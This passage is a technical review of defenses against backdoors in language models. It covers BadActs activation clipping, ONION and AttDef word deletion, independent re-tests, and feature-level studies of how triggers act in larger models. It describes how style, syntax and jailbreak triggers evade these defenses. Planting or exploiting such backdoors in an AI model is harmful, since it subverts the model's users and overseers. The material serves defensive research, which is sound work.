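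For a second backdoor in the same study, which makes the model refuse requests, the quality of the signal along the backdoor direction was two to four orders of magnitude lower.

### The Gaussian assumption

Yi and colleagues assume that a neuron's clean activations follow a normal distribution, which makes three standard deviations a natural limit. A clean text should then put 0.27% of the neurons out of range, about 25 of 9,216. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one activation in nine lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would allow up to 1,024 out-of-range neurons for an average text.

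The detector can tolerate a fair amount of error here because BadActs takes its threshold from the scores of real clean texts, not from the normal distribution. If texts in the clean sample typically have 60 neurons out of range instead of 25, the threshold moves down to match. The threshold can't come from a formula because the neurons are not independent. If they were, the count for clean texts would rarely differ from its average of 25 by more than 15, but an unusual clean text can shift many related neurons at once and put hundreds out of range.

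Neurons that respond differently to different classes are a more serious problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations in language models are roughly Gaussian for each concept, with means that differ between concepts. Pooled over all concepts, they form a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose a neuron in a sentiment classifier averages 1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. In a balanced sample the pooled mean is 0 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.02, so the three-sigma range runs from −3.06 to 3.06. An activation of 2.5 is within this range, even though it is 7.5 standard deviations above the average for positive reviews.

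A pooled range also misses changes that move an activation from one class's normal values to another's. If the trigger moves this neuron from −1 to 1 on a negative review, the activation is the same as on a positive review. The score does not detect the change and clipping does not remove it, even though it helps the attacker. Neurons close to the output are the most likely to behave like this because they separate the classes. BadActs therefore depends on the trigger also causing changes that no clean class produces, probably in earlier blocks. A defender could estimate a separate range for each class from labeled clean texts, but each range would then use only part of an already small sample.

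### Deleting words instead

Before BadActs, defenders who wanted to repair triggered texts mostly worked on the words. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that an inserted trigger makes a sentence read badly. They measure this with GPT-2, a language model, through its perplexity, a number that rises when the model finds a text hard to predict. The suspicion score of word i is

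score(i) = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and gives the rest to the classifier. The defender tunes the threshold on clean texts, or sets it to zero if there are none.

In a test with a rare-word trigger in BERT, ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 film reviews. The attack success rate was 18% on those reviews and 100% on the other 222, or 38% overall. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by about one percentage point, and 71% of clean reviews lost no words.

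The scores do not always separate triggers from ordinary words. In one clean review, "soccer" scored 86.90, while the trigger "mb" in a poisoned review scored 86.88, so any threshold that removes "mb" also removes "soccer". When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, ONION cut the ASR on the same dataset only from 100% to 76%. Removing one word from a fluent sentence barely changes the perplexity. Qi and colleagues also say that syntactic triggers and word substitutions are hard for ONION to defend against.

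Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, ask the classifier itself which words matter. Their method, AttDef, has three steps:

1. ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, screens the input. If it finds none, the text goes to the classifier unchanged.
2. AttDef traces the classifier's prediction back through the network and gives each word a score for its contribution. A trigger that flips the label should score high.
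3. AttDef replaces the high-scoring words with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, so that the other words keep their positions, and the classifier reads the text again.

The score threshold is set so that accuracy on clean texts falls by at most two points. When the defender had only the finished model, AttDef lowered the ASR by an average of 48 points over four datasets and ONION by 44, but the reductions varied widely by dataset. On film reviews of about 230 words, AttDef lowered the ASR by 51 points and ONION by almost nothing, because one word hardly affects the perplexity of a long text. On tweets, ONION lowered it by 64 points and AttDef by 24.

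Like the BadActs detector, AttDef's ELECTRA screen is meant to spare clean texts, but it has no setting to limit the share of clean inputs it flags. It flagged 24% of clean short reviews and 93% of clean long ones. Li and colleagues state that AttDef works only against fixed, inserted triggers.

Newer attacks have made word deletion less reliable. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION on large language models that classify news articles and questions. After deletion, the ASR was between 2% and 50% for one attack, depending on the model and dataset, but stayed at 98% to 100% for several others.

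Activation clipping can adjust an activation by any amount, instead of only keeping or deleting a word. Deleting a word such as "not" by mistake can reverse the meaning of a review, whereas clipping a clean activation that is just past its bound changes it only slightly. Yi and colleagues give this as a reason to expect less damage to clean content.

Word deletion needs less from the defender, though. ONION doesn't use the classifier's internals, so it also works when the model runs on someone else's server and the user sees only the labels. BadActs needs access to every block's output and a set of clean texts to fit the ranges. ONION also shows the user which words it removed. If "cf" keeps appearing among them, the user has probably found the trigger, while a list of 400 out-of-range neurons gives little information about what in the text caused it.

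## How well the ranges work on text, and what that says about the premise

Yi and colleagues tested BadActs (Findings of the ACL, August 2024) on BERT-base with four datasets, including SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative) and AG News (news articles sorted into four topics). Each attack used one of the four trigger types described above and poisoned 20% of the training data.

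### Results in the original tests

The detector's average AUROC, the probability that it rates a random triggered text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 95.80%. The best competing detector reached 86.09%, and guessing would give 50%.

With the full defense, the ASR averaged 23.90%, compared with 71.23% for AttDef, which masks suspicious words. AttDef works only against inserted triggers, so the style and syntax attacks probably explain much of the gap.

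Recovered accuracy with BadActs averaged 73.71%. Rewriting a review in the style of an old Bible translation can make it hard for any classifier to label, so the right comparison is with models that have no backdoor. They labeled 85.10% of the same triggered texts correctly, 11.4 points more than BadActs. In a two-class task, every mistake on a triggered text produces the attacker's label, so an ASR near zero was not possible on these inputs.

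Results differ widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. BadActs removed most of the effect of rare-word triggers, but on SST-2 the style trigger still had an attack success rate above 50%, so the repaired classifier was wrong about most texts with that trigger.

The published table misprints the SST-2 result for the syntax trigger. It gives 51.21% for both ASR and recovered accuracy, but with two classes they must add up to 100%, as they do in the other two-class rows. The published averages are correct only if the ASR was 48.79%. The style trigger is therefore the only one whose ASR stayed above 50%, though getting 51% of syntax-triggered reviews right is barely better than chance.

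#### Clipping every input

Yi and colleagues also ran the defense without its detector, clipping the activations of every text. The average ASR fell from 23.90% to 22.31%, and clean accuracy was 90.71%.

The detector let through some triggered texts that clipping would have corrected, but the net effect was only about 1.6% of all triggered texts. Nearly all the remaining attack successes happened even with the ranges in place. Some were ordinary errors on awkward texts, and in the others the trigger must have worked through activations that the ranges allow.

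Some SST-2 figures in the tests with an informed attacker also differ from the main results, even for attacks with no added countermeasure. These figures match the results without the detector, so these tests apparently clipped every input.

An attacker who knows how BadActs works could target its detector instead of its ranges, so that BadActs never clips the triggered text. A test that clips every input cannot reveal this weakness.

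### Evidence that triggers shift activations in text

There is little direct evidence for the premise. Yi and colleagues plotted the activation distributions of only two of the 9,216 neurons that BadActs covers, both in the same layer. They say that activations can shift up or down and that the mechanism needs further study.

The paper does not compare two-sided ranges with upper caps alone, in either the main results or the appendix. That comparison would have been the most useful test of whether text triggers work by lowering activations. Upper caps alone might have stopped nearly as many attacks.

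The detector's high AUROC is broader evidence, because it means triggered texts usually push more neurons out of range than clean texts do. But the text itself could be the cause, since a film review in biblical English would probably produce unusual activations even in a model without a backdoor. To show that the backdoor is responsible, researchers would need to run the same triggered texts through such a model.

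### Tests by other groups on BERT

Two later papers, *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) and *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), compare their own defenses with BadActs. Both use BERT-base, a poisoning rate of 20% and the same four types of trigger. The table shows the ASR after BadActs. "Tweets" is a hate speech dataset.

| Trigger | SST-2, Hu and colleagues | SST-2, Zhang and colleagues | Tweets, Zhang and colleagues | AG News, Zhang and colleagues |
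|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 37.8% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 92.8% |
| Inserted sentence | 53.9% | 50.6% | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| Writing style | 45.6% | 56.8% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| Sentence structure | 42.1% | 82.3% | 39.8% | 57.2% |

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, BadActs reduced average ASR from 93.29% to 51.06%. That remaining ASR is more than twice the average originally reported for BadActs, although the datasets are not quite the same. Average clean accuracy fell only from 91.86% to 89.89%.

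The largest disagreement is on AG News, where Yi and colleagues reported an ASR of 2% to 12% and the re-test found 57% to 93%. In the re-test, the rare-word attack succeeded more often with BadActs (92.8%) than with no defense (83.6%). Clipping might push a few texts into the target class, but a nine-point increase is strange for a defense that worked almost perfectly against the same type of trigger on tweets.

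One possible cause is that some of the texts used to fit BadActs's ranges were poisoned. BadActs needs texts known to be clean, but Zhang and colleagues consider a defender who has the poisoned training set and doesn't know which texts are poisoned. They don't say which texts they used to fit the ranges. If some contained triggers, the ranges would be too wide, which would explain why BadActs failed to stop the attacks but not why one of them became more successful.

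Their own defense left an average ASR of 14.3%, but it reconstructs the trigger from the training set and then retrains the model, so it needs more than a post-training defender has. Both groups also had an interest in showing their own method was better, but both found that the sentence, style and syntax backdoors survive to a substantial degree on SST-2. The original results for style and syntax were not much better.

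### The detector on other language models

Hu and colleagues also tested the BadActs detector on BART, a language model from about the same time as BERT that can also write text, and on LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small modern text generators. The table shows the share of triggered SST-2 texts that the detector missed when it wrongly flagged about 5% of clean texts.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
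|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.3% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| Inserted sentence | 0% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 7.0% |
| Writing style | 60.2% | 0% | 9.3% | 0.1% |

On BERT, the detector caught nearly all the inserted triggers and missed most of the style triggers. On the other three models, it caught most style triggers and missed most rare words. This may be because the score ignores how far out of range a neuron is. A rare word that strongly affects only a few neurons would hardly change the score, while a style that runs through the whole text could affect many neurons. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

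These miss rates are probably higher than BadActs would have in normal use, because Yi and colleagues allow false alarms on 20% of clean texts. For the rare word in Qwen, the detector had an AUROC of 94.2%, so it ranked most triggered texts as more suspicious than most clean ones, but the threshold was too strict to flag them.

The comparison covers detection only. Hu and colleagues ran the clipping step on BERT but not on the other models. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of per-neuron ranges as a backdoor defense for a large generative model.

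### What triggers do inside larger language models

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on larger models in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, which covers models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They studied sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and often has a clearer meaning than any single neuron.

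Their design includes a control that the BadActs experiments lacked. They ran clean and triggered texts through both a clean model and a backdoored one, and measured how far the target logit exceeded the true class's logit. For a phrase trigger in Gemma-2-9B, trained to classify AG News articles, the backdoor raised this gap by 18.7 points. The trigger alone, in the clean model, raised it by 0.5, and the poisoned weights alone, on clean texts, had almost no effect. The shift therefore came from the backdoor rather than from the strangeness of the text.

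For each attack, Zeng and colleagues then picked the 60 features that contributed most to the shift and sorted them into four types. The table gives one example of each type, with its average activation in each condition. The last two columns give the number of features of that type across three triggers, first for attacks that change the labels of poisoned texts and then for clean-label attacks, which leave the labels unchanged.

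| Type of feature | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, triggered text | Backdoored model, clean text | Backdoored model, triggered text | Count, changed labels | Count, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 91 | 38 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 32 | 74 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 15 | 35 |

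The interaction features behave as the large-activation premise predicts. They barely activate unless the input contains the trigger and the model has the backdoored weights, and then they activate strongly. A cap just above their clean values would remove most of that activation. Interaction features make up half of the features in attacks that change labels but only about a fifth in clean-label attacks.

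An upper cap has no effect on the suppressed features, about a fifth of the total, because the trigger switches them off. The suppressed feature in the table contributed 5.47 points to the target's lead, compared with 4.34 for the interaction feature. This supports the two-sided view of Yi and colleagues, but a feature is a pattern across many neurons, so a fall in a feature does not mean that all the neurons behind it became less active.

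A lower bound does not always help either. Suppose a backdoor suppresses a feature that averages 13 on clean texts but is close to zero on some of them. A range that covers all the clean texts would start near zero, so clipping would leave the feature switched off.

In the example of a weight-modified feature, the activation is high whenever the model is backdoored, with or without a trigger. A defender who fits ranges to clean texts in the backdoored model would treat 9.5 as normal, and the triggered value of 9.8 would hardly stand out. The defender could see that 9.5 is abnormal only by comparing it with the activation in a clean model, which a post-training defender usually doesn't have.

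#### Resetting the features

Zeng and colleagues tested whether these features cause the attack by resetting suspicious ones to reference values while the model ran. Unlike clipping, this replaces an activation even if it lies within the clean range, and the reference values come from a different model. One version used the public base model that the attacker had started from, and the other used a clean model fine-tuned for the same task.

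With the base model as the reference, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 90% to at most 15.2% on SST-2 and AG News, for all three models and both kinds of attack. On a third dataset, about safety behavior, the ASR was as high as 28.2%. Clean accuracy was at most 4.1 points below that of an unattacked model. With the clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the ASR was at most 15.4% in every setting.

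The reported results for both versions come from the setting with the lowest ASR among those that barely reduced clean accuracy. A defender without triggered texts could not choose the setting this way, so the figures are closer to a best case. Zeng and colleagues describe the experiment mainly as a test of cause and effect, not as a finished defense. It shows that these backdoors depend on a limited set of features, but it does not show that caps at the top of the clean range would stop them.

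### Triggers that make activations look more normal

The premise may suit a chatbot less well than a classifier. An attacker may want a trigger that makes the chatbot answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted such backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared each layer's activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger.

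In the first layer, harmful requests produced similar activations with and without the trigger. In deeper layers, the activations for triggered requests resembled those for harmless ones. The trigger seems to make the model process a harmful request as an ordinary one. Ranges fitted to harmless requests would then have little to clip, because the attack moves activations toward the clean values. However, the comparison measured similarity across whole layers, so it could have missed extreme values in a few neurons.

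DeCNIP, a defense by the same researchers, deletes 0.1% of the neurons and cut the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms across six models. Those neurons must have been important to the backdoors, but the result does not show that their activations were unusually large.

Triggers can also leave signs that no limit on a single neuron would detect. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in Llama 2, the parts of a transformer block that determine how much each token draws on the others, in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*. On triggered texts, many heads focused on the same tokens. The 99th percentile of the similarity between heads rose from 0.91 to 0.99 for a rare-word trigger and from 0.89 to 0.97 for a syntactic one. Attention weights never exceed 1, and each can be normal even when the heads are abnormally similar.

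### Limits along a direction

If a backdoor spreads its effect over many neurons, a defender could limit a weighted sum of their activations instead of each one separately. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* offers some support for this approach. In tests on two model families and six attacks, it found that a single direction in activation space could represent the backdoor. But this direction overlapped with the one the models use to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it made them less safe. The method also needs information about the trigger, which a defender with an unfamiliar model does not have.

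Researchers have already tried limits of this kind in large models, though not against backdoors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes "activation capping" for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to counter prompts that draw a model out of its usual assistant role to get harmful answers. Despite the name, the method sets a minimum. It measures how far the activations point along a direction associated with the assistant role, and raises the value if it falls below that minimum.

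The choice of direction mattered. Capping along the main axis of variation among the roles the models could play reduced their general abilities more and was worse at preventing harmful answers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that capping thresholds set on English did not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. Ranges fitted to English reviews could have the same problem if users wrote in another language.
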